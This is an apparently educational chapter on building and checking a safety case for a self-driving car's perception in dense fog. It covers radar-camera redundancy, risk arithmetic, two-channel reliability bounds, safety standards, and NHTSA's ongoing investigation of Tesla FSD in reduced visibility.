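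In clear weather, if the camera misses one vehicle in 10,000 and the car comes up behind a vehicle every 10 km, the camera misses one vehicle every 100,000 km, while the radar produces 100 false reports. Slowing down for all of them would cause ten times as many needless slowdowns as the car's limit of one per 10,000 km, and drivers who experience this "phantom braking" may switch the system off. A reasonable rule is to slow down for a radar report alone in fog, but in clear weather to require the camera to confirm it or the echo to last longer. The car can stop accelerating in the meantime, which has little effect if the report is false.

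Some engineers argue that a second sensor makes a car less safe, because the car cannot determine which sensor is correct when they disagree, and Tesla removed radar from its cars. This argument is partly right. False radar reports cause needless braking, and fusion software adds faults of its own, as the Uber crash showed. A rule that requires both channels to agree before the car brakes would also miss more vehicles than the camera alone, 78 instead of 50 in the matched recordings.

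But removing the radar ends the disagreement without correcting the camera's errors. The car would still miss those 50 vehicles, instead of the 12 it would miss if it acted on either channel, and it would have no sign that anything was wrong. The developers can always write a rule that ignores the radar in conditions where its reports do more harm than good. A second sensor therefore makes the car less safe only if the rule for combining the channels or its software is faulty, and the developers can test both. The argument for using cameras alone is strongest in clear weather, where the camera rarely misses anything, and weakest in fog.

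A rule that changes with the weather also creates a new common cause of failure. If the visibility meter wrongly indicates clear air, the car will wait for the camera to confirm a lorry that the camera cannot detect. The fog monitor uses the same meter, so it will not slow the car down. The developers can reduce this risk by measuring visibility in two ways, for example with the light-scattering instrument and from the contrast of road markings, and applying the fog rule whenever either measurement indicates fog.

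## Writing the mitigation into the safety argument

The car's developers now have to show that their design makes the risk from dense fog acceptable. The monitor measures visibility using a light-scattering instrument and the contrast of road markings. The car slows as visibility falls, and below 100 metres it also asks the driver to take over. A separate radar channel can brake for a vehicle the camera has missed.

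### The argument in six claims

The top claim is that the risk of hitting a vehicle ahead in dense fog is acceptably low. Six smaller claims support it:

1. *The developers do not know how often the detector misses vehicles when visibility is below 100 metres, so they assume that it misses all of them.* The evidence is the test record, sorted by visibility, which contains only twenty images of such fog. The main challenge is that the gap may be wider than this. If the team recorded lighter fog only by day, it knows little about lighter fog at night either.
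2. *More training data cannot close the gap, because the camera does not capture enough information.* The evidence is a set of staged recordings in which neither experts nor a model trained on raw sensor data could find a lorry at the stopping distance. But this may hold only in the thickest fog. At 50 metres' visibility, raw data might still reveal the lorry, so for that range the developers need another reason, such as the 3,000 fresh encounters that each new version of the detector would need.
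3. *The monitor and the radar cover that cause.* The monitor measures the loss of visibility directly, and radio waves pass through fog with little loss. Comparisons with a reference instrument and radar trials with stationary lorries in real fog support the claim. The strongest objection is that the light-scattering instrument samples the air around the car, while the dangerous fog may lie ahead. Road markings show conditions further ahead, but only where they are visible and in good repair.
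4. *The protections act in time.* The developers have measured the delay from alarm to braking, and have timed drivers who did not expect an alarm. A fog bank with a sharper edge than they allowed for, or a driver who needs seven seconds, would defeat the claim.
5. *The protections rarely fail in the same encounter.* The evidence comes from recordings of the same vehicles by every channel, and from tests that disturb shared power supplies, clocks and software. Wet snow is one challenge, because it can cover both the radar and the instrument that measures visibility.
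6. *The remaining risk is acceptable.* The developers calculate it and compare it with a limit that they agreed beforehand. A reviewer can dispute the limit as well as the calculation.

In the two-part structure of Hawkins and colleagues, claims 3 to 6 belong to the safety argument. Claims 1 and 2 belong to the confidence argument, because they explain why the developers do not rely on the camera in dense fog. If claim 2 is false, the developers have missed a chance to make the car safer, but it is no more dangerous than they calculated, because they already assume that the detector misses everything.

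Hawkins and colleagues also advise checking whether separate lines of argument share an underlying deficit. Suppose the team used the same reference instrument to measure visibility in the monitor and radar trials. If it showed 50 metres when true visibility was 100, both trials took place in thinner fog than the safety case states. That one calibration error would undermine both results, even though they appear to support each other.

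### Calculating the remaining risk

Suppose the car enters dense fog 0.001 times per hour of driving and comes up behind a vehicle on 10% of those occasions. If the camera always misses the vehicle, the car makes 0.001 × 0.10 = 10⁻⁴ dangerous errors per hour without other protection. The monitor misses 5% of these encounters, and when it does raise the alarm, the fallback fails in 10%. Together they fail in

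0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

of encounters. The radar misses 2% of vehicles. If its failures are independent of the others, all the protections fail together in 0.145 × 0.02 = 0.0029 of encounters. If 1% of encounters defeat every protection through a shared cause, the figure becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0029 = 0.0129.

| Protection | Dangerous errors per 1,000 encounters | Dangerous errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
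| None | 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Monitor and fallback | 145 | 1.45 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The same with radar that fails independently | 2.9 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The same, but 1% of encounters defeat everything | 12.9 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

Shared failures account for more than three-quarters of the risk in the last row. Halving the radar's miss rate would reduce the 12.9 errors only to 11.4, while halving the shared failures would reduce them to 7.9.

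If the car brakes on a radar report alone only when the monitor indicates fog, the radar is useless whenever the monitor misses the fog. Even if the protections share no other cause of failure, they fail together in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.052 of encounters, 18 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. The developers need to let a persistent radar echo trigger braking whatever the monitor indicates.

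None of these designs meets the limit of one dangerous error per 1,000 encounters, which is 10⁻⁷ per hour here. A design would meet it with a monitor that misses 2% of encounters, a fallback that fails in 1%, a radar that misses 2%, and shared failures in no more than four encounters in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate of shared failures separately would take about 7,500 encounters without one. Testing all the protections together against the overall limit would take about 3,000 encounters. A design that only just meets the limit would pass that test one time in 20, so the developers need a margin.

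The rate of encounters also needs evidence. Earlier examples assumed one encounter with a vehicle in dense fog per 50,000 km. At 100 km/h that is 0.002 per hour, twenty times the rate used here, and using it would raise every hourly figure in the table twentyfold.

The limit of one in 1,000 also needs a justification. In their report on AI systems, Bloomfield and Rushby put the fatal accident rate on American roads at a little over 10 per billion miles. They consider a target of one death per billion miles for self-driving cars, but doubt that the public would accept even that. They quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who said that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the existing toll, would be a disaster. At 100 km/h, one death per billion miles is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If one in ten dangerous errors in fog kills someone, then fog, though rare, accounts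 for about a sixth of that allowance in a car that just meets its fog limit.

False alarms also add risk. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) multiply the risk of a missed response by how often a response is needed, but they cannot do this for false alarms, which happen when no response is needed. The car may slow needlessly once in 10,000 km, or about 0.011 times per hour at 110 km/h. That is about 110 needless slowdowns for every vehicle it meets in dense fog. If one in 100,000 of these slowdowns leads to a rear-end collision, the monitor causes 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, slightly more than the whole limit for fog.

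### Pairing a complex channel with one that may be perfect

Multiplying two miss rates is valid only if the failures are independent, which developers can rarely demonstrate. Littlewood and Rushby found a different product that does not require independent failures. In their system, either of two channels can bring about a safe state. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail in a way that matters for safety.

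Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, which is an occasion when the system must act. Let *p*_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. The bound follows in three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
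3. B either contains a fault or does not, whichever demand comes next. A's failure on today's demand therefore does not change the probability that B is imperfect, and the bound is *p*_A × *p*_B.

Step 3 does not work for two channels that are both known to fail, because they tend to fail on the same hard demands.

The idea arose from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its primary protection system, which can shut down the reactor, contains about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly have claimed that it had no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby mention a similar arrangement in some pacemakers and defibrillators, which have a hardware "safety core" behind a more complex main system.

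Assessors do not know *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and a doubt about one may affect their estimate of the other. If A fails in a test, for example, they may wonder whether the developers of both channels misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* that some shared cause defeats both, which gives a bound of about

*C* + *P*_A × *P*_B,

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the assessors' estimates. They consider 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻² plausible values for a highly assured system. The total is 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from shared causes. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ reduces the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays just above 10⁻⁵. British assessors commonly refuse to accept claims below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, partly because such doubts always remain.

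Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, offer another way to treat the estimates. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

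The result has demanding conditions:

- Each channel can make the system safe without the other.
- Engineers can analyse the whole of the simple channel, including its sensors.
- The simple channel has never failed in the tests that support the claim. One failure disproves perfection, and the developers must then replace the channel.
- Perfection refers to the safety of the system. A channel can follow its own specification exactly and still fail, because the specification is wrong.
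- The channels share very little, and *C* allows for what they do share.

An incident in February 2005 shows why the specification matters. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled fuel transfer, and the one judged healthier sent the commands. That computer had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. An independent device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, and they regard the incident as essentially a common-cause failure. A car that ignores its radar until the camera confirms the reading has a similar weakness.

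The car's monitor does not meet the conditions. It depends on a driver, who is certainly not perfect, and its light-scattering instrument cannot detect a sharp-edged fog bank ahead. The developers could restrict the claim to fog with gentler edges and include the rest in *C*. But they assume the camera always fails in dense fog, so *p*_A is 1 and the bound is no better than *p*_B. A 1% chance of imperfection would leave ten dangerous errors per 1,000 encounters.

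The bound is more useful with radar as channel A, since 0.02 × 0.01 is only 0.0002. But the simple channel would then have to perform the complex task of making the car safe without a driver, perhaps by steering it off the carriageway in fog.

The shuttle bus that stays in its depot on foggy mornings fits the result better. Suppose its scheduling software fails to hold it back on one foggy morning in 100, and a hard-wired switch on a visibility meter also stops the motor from starting in fog. If engineers put the chance of a design fault in the switch at 1%, the probability that the bus leaves on a foggy morning is at most 1 in 10,000, plus *C*. Neither safeguard protects a bus already on the road when fog forms.

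A learned monitor seldom qualifies because its developers usually know that it makes mistakes. The monitor that Vardal and colleagues trained on hazy road signs put 8% of its test images in the wrong group. For such a monitor *p*_B is 1, so the errors it catches do not lower the bound. Its developers instead have to measure how often it and the other channel fail together. A small learned model can be an exception. Engineers can check every branch of a decision tree that has a dozen branches and takes two instrument readings as input, but they still have to show that those readings identify every dangerous condition.

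Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "unassuredly guarded" if its guards depend on machine learning. They also consider a conventional guard that checks planned manoeuvres against the main system's list of nearby objects. Engineers can verify this guard's software, but it cannot protect the car from a lorry that is missing from the list.

### Judging the doubt that remains

The risk calculation holds only if the argument behind it is correct. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) uses the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt part of an argument. An unresolved defeater leaves the claim unsupported, however much evidence the developers have for it. If nobody knows how often wet snow covers both the radar and the visibility instrument, claim 5 is unsupported, and so is the top claim.

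Assurance 2.0 is stricter than the approach of Hawkins and colleagues, who accept steps in which the smaller claims make the larger one only probable. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. For example, "the monitor works in fog" and "the radar works in fog" do not together prove that the car is safe in fog. The developers must add that at least one of them works in every encounter, or in all but a stated share. This lets a reviewer see the weakest assumption. However, developers often cannot prove the added claim and have to record their uncertainty as a residual doubt.

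Bloomfield and Rushby show that the probability of the top claim being false is at most the sum of three probabilities: that a step is not deductive, that the evidence is wrong, and that a valid step does not apply to this system. If the developers put these at 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2%, they can be at least 99% confident in the claim.

Whether 99% confidence is enough depends on what happens if the claim is false. If the car would then have no protection in fog and make 10⁻⁴ dangerous errors per hour, the 1% doubt alone contributes 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the limit. If the error rate would rise only to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the same doubt contributes 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, about an eighth of the limit. A second protection with separate evidence is therefore valuable even when the developers trust the first, because it reduces the harm if they are wrong.

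Assurance 2.0 grades doubts by this combination of likelihood and consequence:

| Grade | Meaning | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | The doubt alone exceeds the threshold for concern, so the developers must remove or reduce it. | Wet snow may cover both sensors. |
| Minor | The doubt is below the threshold, but many like it could exceed it together. | A person may have mislabelled one of the test encounters. |
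| Negligible | Even many such doubts together stay below the threshold. | Clocks differ by a millisecond, in which the car travels 3 cm. |

Developers should count minor doubts, because ten may be acceptable when a hundred would not be. Bloomfield and Rushby require developers to investigate and resolve any suspicion that a reasoning step is wrong, rather than treat it as a residual doubt. Experts grade doubts by judgement, which is a weakness where they lack evidence. A reviewer should ask what evidence would move a doubt from minor to significant, and whether anyone has looked for it.

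More tests reduce some doubts but not others. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses a scale of four levels, which separates the radar in fog from an out-of-distribution score meant to catch conditions that nobody has named:

| Level of uncertainty | Radar in dense fog | Out-of-distribution score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chance | The radar misses some vehicles and finds others. | The score flags some new situations and not others. |
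| 2. Statistical confidence | 20 misses in 1,000 encounters give an upper bound of about 2.9%. | New situations are rare, so the bound is loose. |
| 3. Completeness of the evidence | Trials can cover several regions, seasons and types of vehicle. | Nobody can list what the trials should include. |
| 4. Knowledge of what matters | Physics explains why fog hardly weakens the signal. | Developers often do not know why the model fails. |

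The paper argues that confidence in out-of-distribution detectors is weakest at the third and fourth levels. Experiments can precisely measure a detector's detection rate on one set of unfamiliar images, but they do not show that those images represent what the car will encounter. The paper recommends dedicated tests, including some on synthetic data, and suggests simplifying the task so that the system has to detect any obstacle, whether or not it is a person. Where doubt remains, it recommends restricting the conditions of use.

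### Offsetting one unknown with another

The developers do not know how well the camera works in dense fog, and they know only partly how well the monitor and radar work. Critics can reasonably object that the safety case has replaced one gap with two. They are right if the monitor or radar relies on the same evidence that is missing for the camera, as a monitor trained on the same twenty fog images would.

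The objection fails if the developers can measure the new protection where they could not measure the old one. They assume that the camera always fails, so they need only an upper bound on how often the other protections fail together. About 3,000 encounters in real fog without a joint failure would support the limit of one in 1,000, even though they would not show whether the true rate is one in 2,000 or one in a million.

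However, the developers cannot collect such a test set for unknown kinds of situations, and without evidence they should assume that the monitor catches none of them. Radar may deserve some credit, because it can detect an object without recognising it.

The kinds of situation that occur only once in the record can provide some evidence of how well the protection handles new kinds. In the earlier example, a million scenes contained 500 such kinds, so the probability that the next scene would be of a new kind was 0.0005. The developers can remove those 500 scenes, rebuild any learned part of the protection without them, and then test the protection on them. Each scene is then as new to the system as a future surprise would be. If the protection fails in 20 of the 500, its failure rate on new kinds is about 4%, with an upper bound of about 6%. Scenes of a new kind on which the protection fails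 would then make up at most about 0.0005 × 0.06 = 0.00003 of all scenes, or one in 33,000.

The estimate relies on a record that leaves out situations no sensor or person noticed, and those are the ones most likely to defeat the protection. It also assumes that future roads will resemble past ones. The estimate can support a limited deployment, but the developers should not combine it with the fog figures as if the two were equally certain.

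### What the standards require

ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, is the closest match to the fog problem. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design is inadequate for the situation. As *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* explains, the weakness stays hidden until a "triggering condition", such as fog, exposes it. Developers must define acceptance criteria for each safety goal and pass them down to functions such as perception. They must also reduce the risk from known and unknown triggering conditions. The standard's measures include improving or adding sensors, restricting the function and handing control to the driver.

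ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It requires an assurance argument for the AI system and treats monitors and redundancy as architectural measures that need their own evidence. It also covers monitoring after release, since the inputs may change.

UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. It has sections on redundancy, fault detection and degraded operation, and requires developers to argue that redundant parts are sufficiently isolated from one another. It applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, so the safety case cannot rely on a driver to take over in fog.

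EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. Applicants must judge whether their evidence about training and explainability is sufficient. If it is not, they must add what EASA calls "safety risk mitigation", such as a monitor on the model's output with a conventional backup. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal requirements for trustworthy AI. EASA's approach continues an older one. Littlewood and Rushby cite a position paper in which certification experts from Europe and the Americas recommended diverse, redundant implementations or simple designs for critical software.

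None of these documents sets a catch rate for a monitor or a figure for the independence of two channels. Developers have to choose both and justify them, so two teams can follow the same standard and accept very different risks.

### A reviewer's checklist

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that reviewers end with a written statement of how they understand the system, what they think of its safety case and whether it may enter service. These questions can help them prepare it:

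| Question | Reason to send the safety case back |
|---|---|
| Does it define the gap in measurable terms? | It refers to "fog" without giving a visibility or time of day. |
| Does it show why more data would not be enough? | It says that fog is rare but gives no count of encounters. |
| What does it assume about the model inside the gap? | It uses a miss rate from clear weather or light fog. |
| Did the team test each protection in the real condition? | All the evidence comes from simulated fog. |
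| Do the response times include the slowest drivers? | It gives only an average. |
| Did the team record failures of all the protections in the same encounters? | It multiplies miss rates from separate tests. |
| Can one protection suppress another? | Nobody tested the radar with a monitor that wrongly indicated clear air. |
| Do separate claims rest on the same recordings, instrument or expert? | It counts them as independent support. |
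| Does it claim that any component is perfect? | The component has failed in a test, or the team has retrained it since. |
| Did the team agree the limit before seeing the results? | The limit equals the measured risk. |
| Does the total include harm from false alarms? | It counts them only as an inconvenience. |
| Does every remaining doubt have a grade and a named owner? | It lists minor doubts but never adds them up. |
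| What would the team have to observe in service to withdraw the claim? | It names no such observation. |

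## Checking the mitigation in service: the Tesla reduced-visibility investigation

The safety case for the car is based on tests with staged fog, recruited drivers and a small number of vehicles. Once the car is on sale, its developers can check whether the monitor and the fallback also work on ordinary roads. They have to plan these checks, because a monitor that fails to recognise fog does not record the failure. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, is investigating a possible failure of this kind in about 3.2 million Tesla cars.

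### The inquiry so far

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase of the inquiry, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It also added a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor that is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver, who is the fallback.

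NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four reported crashes and now counts nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or dust, or gave an alert only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

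The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which a Reuters report in Malay Mail describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. In its opening summary for this phase, NHTSA now expresses concern about the updated monitor as well as the original and adds six recent incidents that may be related.

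The inquiry has not established a defect. NHTSA refers to an "alleged defect" and to data that "raise concerns". NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on July 2, contained 24 requests, with answers due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the answers, including those on radar, the individual crashes and changes meant to reduce false alarms. The answers on mileage, timing and alarm counts were still due in August. After both dates had passed, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis and listed no recall resulting from it.

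### Tesla's position

Tesla's reasons for dropping radar come partly from second-hand accounts. 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on an American trade-press report, says that Tesla chief executive Elon Musk overruled engineers who warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. He reportedly conceded later in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. That may have been a fair reason in 2021, since a poor radar causes needless braking. But it is an assumption about the sensors on the market, so a safety case should give it a date and a person responsible for rechecking it.

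In April 2025, Tesla said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation of its cameras in glare. If this means using the camera chip's raw readings, it could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not restore contrast that dense fog has already removed. The claim covers only glare, but the inquiry also covers fog and dust. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars and software versions that have the capability.

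Tesla's main defence, which it has made to regulators and in court, is that it repeatedly told drivers they must be ready to intervene at all times (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). The argument has some force because a driver can see fog without an alarm, but the driver cannot see whether the software has lost track of the lorry ahead. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asks Tesla whether each of fifteen public statements is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", which would give a driver who believed it little reason to take over in fog.

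Tesla also uses a cabin camera to check that the driver is watching the road. According to the owner's manual, as cited by Digital Trends, this check does not work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Low sun could therefore weaken two protections at once, because it dazzles the forward cameras and leads the driver to put on sunglasses.

### Why nine crashes do not give a failure rate

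Calculating a failure rate requires the number of encounters as well as the number of failures. Nine crashes would be about one in 1,100 encounters if cars using FSD had met a vehicle in poor visibility 10,000 times, but about one in 1.1 million if they had done so ten million times. NHTSA's summaries don't include the number of encounters. The agency has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode from July 2024 onward, but those miles include driving in clear weather, and the fatal crash happened before July 2024.

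The crashes also do not show how often the monitor works, because a driver who was warned in time and slowed down had no crash to report. Nine failures could come from a monitor that catches 99.9% of dangerous conditions or from one that catches half.

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. Reports can also arrive late. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reports because many described crashes from several months earlier or more (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). The report of the fatal crash came seven months after it happened, and those months included a whole winter.

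The estimate that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes is weak evidence that it works. Even if the nine were a random sample and the update would have prevented all three, the true share of preventable crashes could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. If Tesla's engineers studied any of the nine while developing the update, those crashes are no longer a fair test of it. It would also take a long time to learn from new crashes whether the update works. Suppose the fleet would average nine crashes over some period without the update, and the update prevents a third of them. NHTSA would need to see three or fewer to be reasonably sure that the drop was not chance, and that would happen only 15% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the improvement would require a period long enough for about 50 crashes without the update.

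Delivering an update does not show that it works. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update because the controls on Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, did not do enough to prevent misuse. According to Digital Trends, NHTSA opened a query four months later into whether the update was adequate, after crashes in cars that had received it.

### What NHTSA asks about the monitor

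The July request shows what evidence a regulator may want from the maker of a runtime monitor. For two updates, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the training, validation and test data. It also asks for ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers the monitor. Ten examples are enough to expose frequent labelling errors but not occasional ones. If a third of the labels are wrong, there is only a 2% chance that all ten examples will look right, but if 5% are wrong, the chance is 60%.

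NHTSA asks for the monitor's alarm threshold and for counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed alarms and cases where it correctly raised no alarm. These counts need careful definitions. A monitor that recognises a fog bank five seconds late may score well when each frame is counted, because it is right in every later frame, but fail a test that requires a timely warning. The maker also has to say whether a missed alarm means that the monitor did not detect fog or did not detect a situation in which the driving software failed.

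NHTSA also asks about changes Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether each one increased missed alarms. Customers complain about needless braking, but they rarely notice a missed alarm unless something goes wrong. Complaints therefore push developers to make the monitor less sensitive, and developers need counts of missed alarms to see how much worse its detection becomes.

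NHTSA also asks for the time between each step from the first sight of fog to the end of automatic driving. For the example car at 110 km/h, the steps to a standstill might be:

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fog comes into view and the monitor recognises it. | 1.5 s | 46 m |
| The car alerts the driver. | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| The driver takes over and the brakes act. | 3.5 s | 107 m |
| The car brakes to a stop at 4 m/s². | 7.6 s | 117 m |

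The total is 285 metres, but the example car's monitor raises the alarm at 165 metres of sight distance. A design that only warns the driver would have to warn them much earlier, so the example car starts slowing by itself. NHTSA asks whether Tesla's cars brake, slow or steer when FSD hands over control.

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and to see any tests of how the change affects drivers. Such a change can weaken the protection even if the monitor stays just as accurate. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of dangerous conditions and drivers fail to respond to 5% of its alarms. The monitor and driver together then fail in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 10%, of cases. If drivers fail to respond to 15% of the quieter alarms, the failure rate rises to about 19%. A quieter alert might still be better if drivers had learned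 to ignore the loud one, so the maker needs to test it with drivers.

NHTSA asks what part each sensor has played in detecting objects since 2020, and how far away the system can detect them in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for everything related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had already submitted. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) links this request to the decision to remove radar. The document's title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it does not show how large the benefit was or whether it applied in fog.

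Recordings from Tesla's older cars could provide better evidence, because those cars had both cameras and radar. If Tesla kept suitable recordings, its engineers could run the current camera software on them and count the vehicles that the software loses in poor visibility but the radar reported. They would need to count stationary vehicles separately, since many car radars discard echoes from them. A high count would support restoring radar, and a low one would support Tesla's view that the radar of the time was inadequate.

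### Logging alarms and missed alarms

Developers can avoid some of Tesla's difficulties by deciding before the car goes on sale what it will record. Each time the monitor raises an alarm, the car should store the visibility readings, the vehicles each channel reported, the alert, the driver's response and the software version. It should store the same data whenever the driver brakes hard or takes over without an alarm. NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it. The car's log should reach back further, perhaps a minute, because the car may have entered the fog earlier than that.

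The car should also attach searchable labels as it records. In a separate inquiry into whether Teslas on FSD had broken traffic laws, Tesla had to review its records by hand. CNA's *Tesla gets 5-week extension in US probe of Full Self-Driving traffic violations* reports that 8,313 records remained and that Tesla could process about 300 a day, or about four weeks of work. Labels the car attaches as it drives will contain errors, but they let developers find most relevant events in minutes and check a sample by hand.

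Missed alarms are harder to find, but other data can help identify them. A roadside weather station may have recorded fog, another car may have raised an alarm on the same stretch two minutes earlier, or the radar may have detected a lorry that the camera did not. The developers also need to review a random sample of periods without an alarm, since these data will not reveal every miss.

Suppose that in one winter the fleet drives for a million minutes without an alarm on roads where weather stations report fog. Reviewers watch a random sample of 3,000 of those minutes (50 hours) and find that visibility was below the threshold in six. The monitor therefore probably missed about 2,000 of the million minutes. If it correctly raised the alarm in another 38,000 minutes, it caught about 95% of the low-visibility minutes. With only six misses in the sample, the true figure could be from 90% to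 98%, or further off if several of the six came from one fog bank. The estimate also excludes fog that no weather station reported. It still measures how well the monitor performs on real roads, which a count of crashes cannot do.

### Indicators that trigger a review

The developers need warning signs that appear more often than crashes. They can find these signs by checking, across the fleet, the assumptions they listed with Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method. These checks support an operational safety argument, the part of the safety case that explains why the car is still safe in use.

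The developers might, for example, assume that the alarm is late or missing in 2% of entries into dense fog. They would then expect two failures in a batch of 100 recorded entries. They could start a review at six or more failures, which would happen by chance in one batch in 65 if the 2% assumption were right. If the failure rate had tripled to 6%, a batch would trigger a review 56% of the time, so two batches would probably be enough to reveal the change. With a lower trigger, the developers would find problems sooner but hold more unnecessary reviews. They have to set the trigger before they see the data, or they may be tempted to explain away a bad batch.

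They should also watch how often drivers brake before the alarm sounds. If they do so more often, the monitor may be getting slower, or drivers may have stopped trusting it. A growing difference between the visibility measured by the light-scattering instrument and the visibility estimated from road markings is also a useful sign. These changes would not prove that the car is unsafe, but they would appear well before the fleet had enough crashes to analyse.

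The developers should investigate every encounter in which all the protections fail, even if nobody is hurt. One such failure is compatible with a limit of one in 1,000, but it may reveal a shared cause that the safety case left out. Whoever leads the review needs the authority to immediately lower the speed limit in fog or switch off automatic driving, so that the same risk doesn't continue during the investigation.

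### Testing again after an update

An update, like the move to the car's own hardware in AMLAS, raises the question of whether old evidence still applies. The developers have to argue that each piece of it transfers to the new version, and repeat the tests where they cannot.

| Change | Evidence that may still apply | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained vehicle detector | Accuracy of the visibility instrument | The distance at which the detector finds vehicles in fog, and how often it and the radar miss the same one |
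| New camera or image processing | Visibility instrument and driver response times | Contrast measurements and every result based on the old images |
| New alarm threshold | Accuracy of the visibility readings | Missed alarms, false alarms and time left to slow down |
| New colour or sound for the alert | Everything up to the alert | Responses of drivers who do not expect it |
| Radar removed | Separate results for the camera and monitor | The whole calculation of remaining risk |

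Tesla has made or announced several of these kinds of changes. For example, photon counting may alter the monitor's images, and NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the alarm threshold as a result. If clearer images let the driving software see further through glare, the old threshold may cause needless alarms. But the alarm may come too late if the monitor's images improve more than the driving software does.

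An update can introduce a fault that doesn't show in the total score. Suppose the old monitor catches 950 of 1,000 recorded fog events and the new one catches 960. The new monitor might catch 35 that the old one missed but miss 25 that the old one caught. Software engineers call those 25 regressions. The developers should look at each one, because they may share a feature, such as unlit roads. The gain of ten is also small enough that it could be due to chance. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain how it defines "regressions", a term that appears often in the company's internal documents, and whether the definition has changed.

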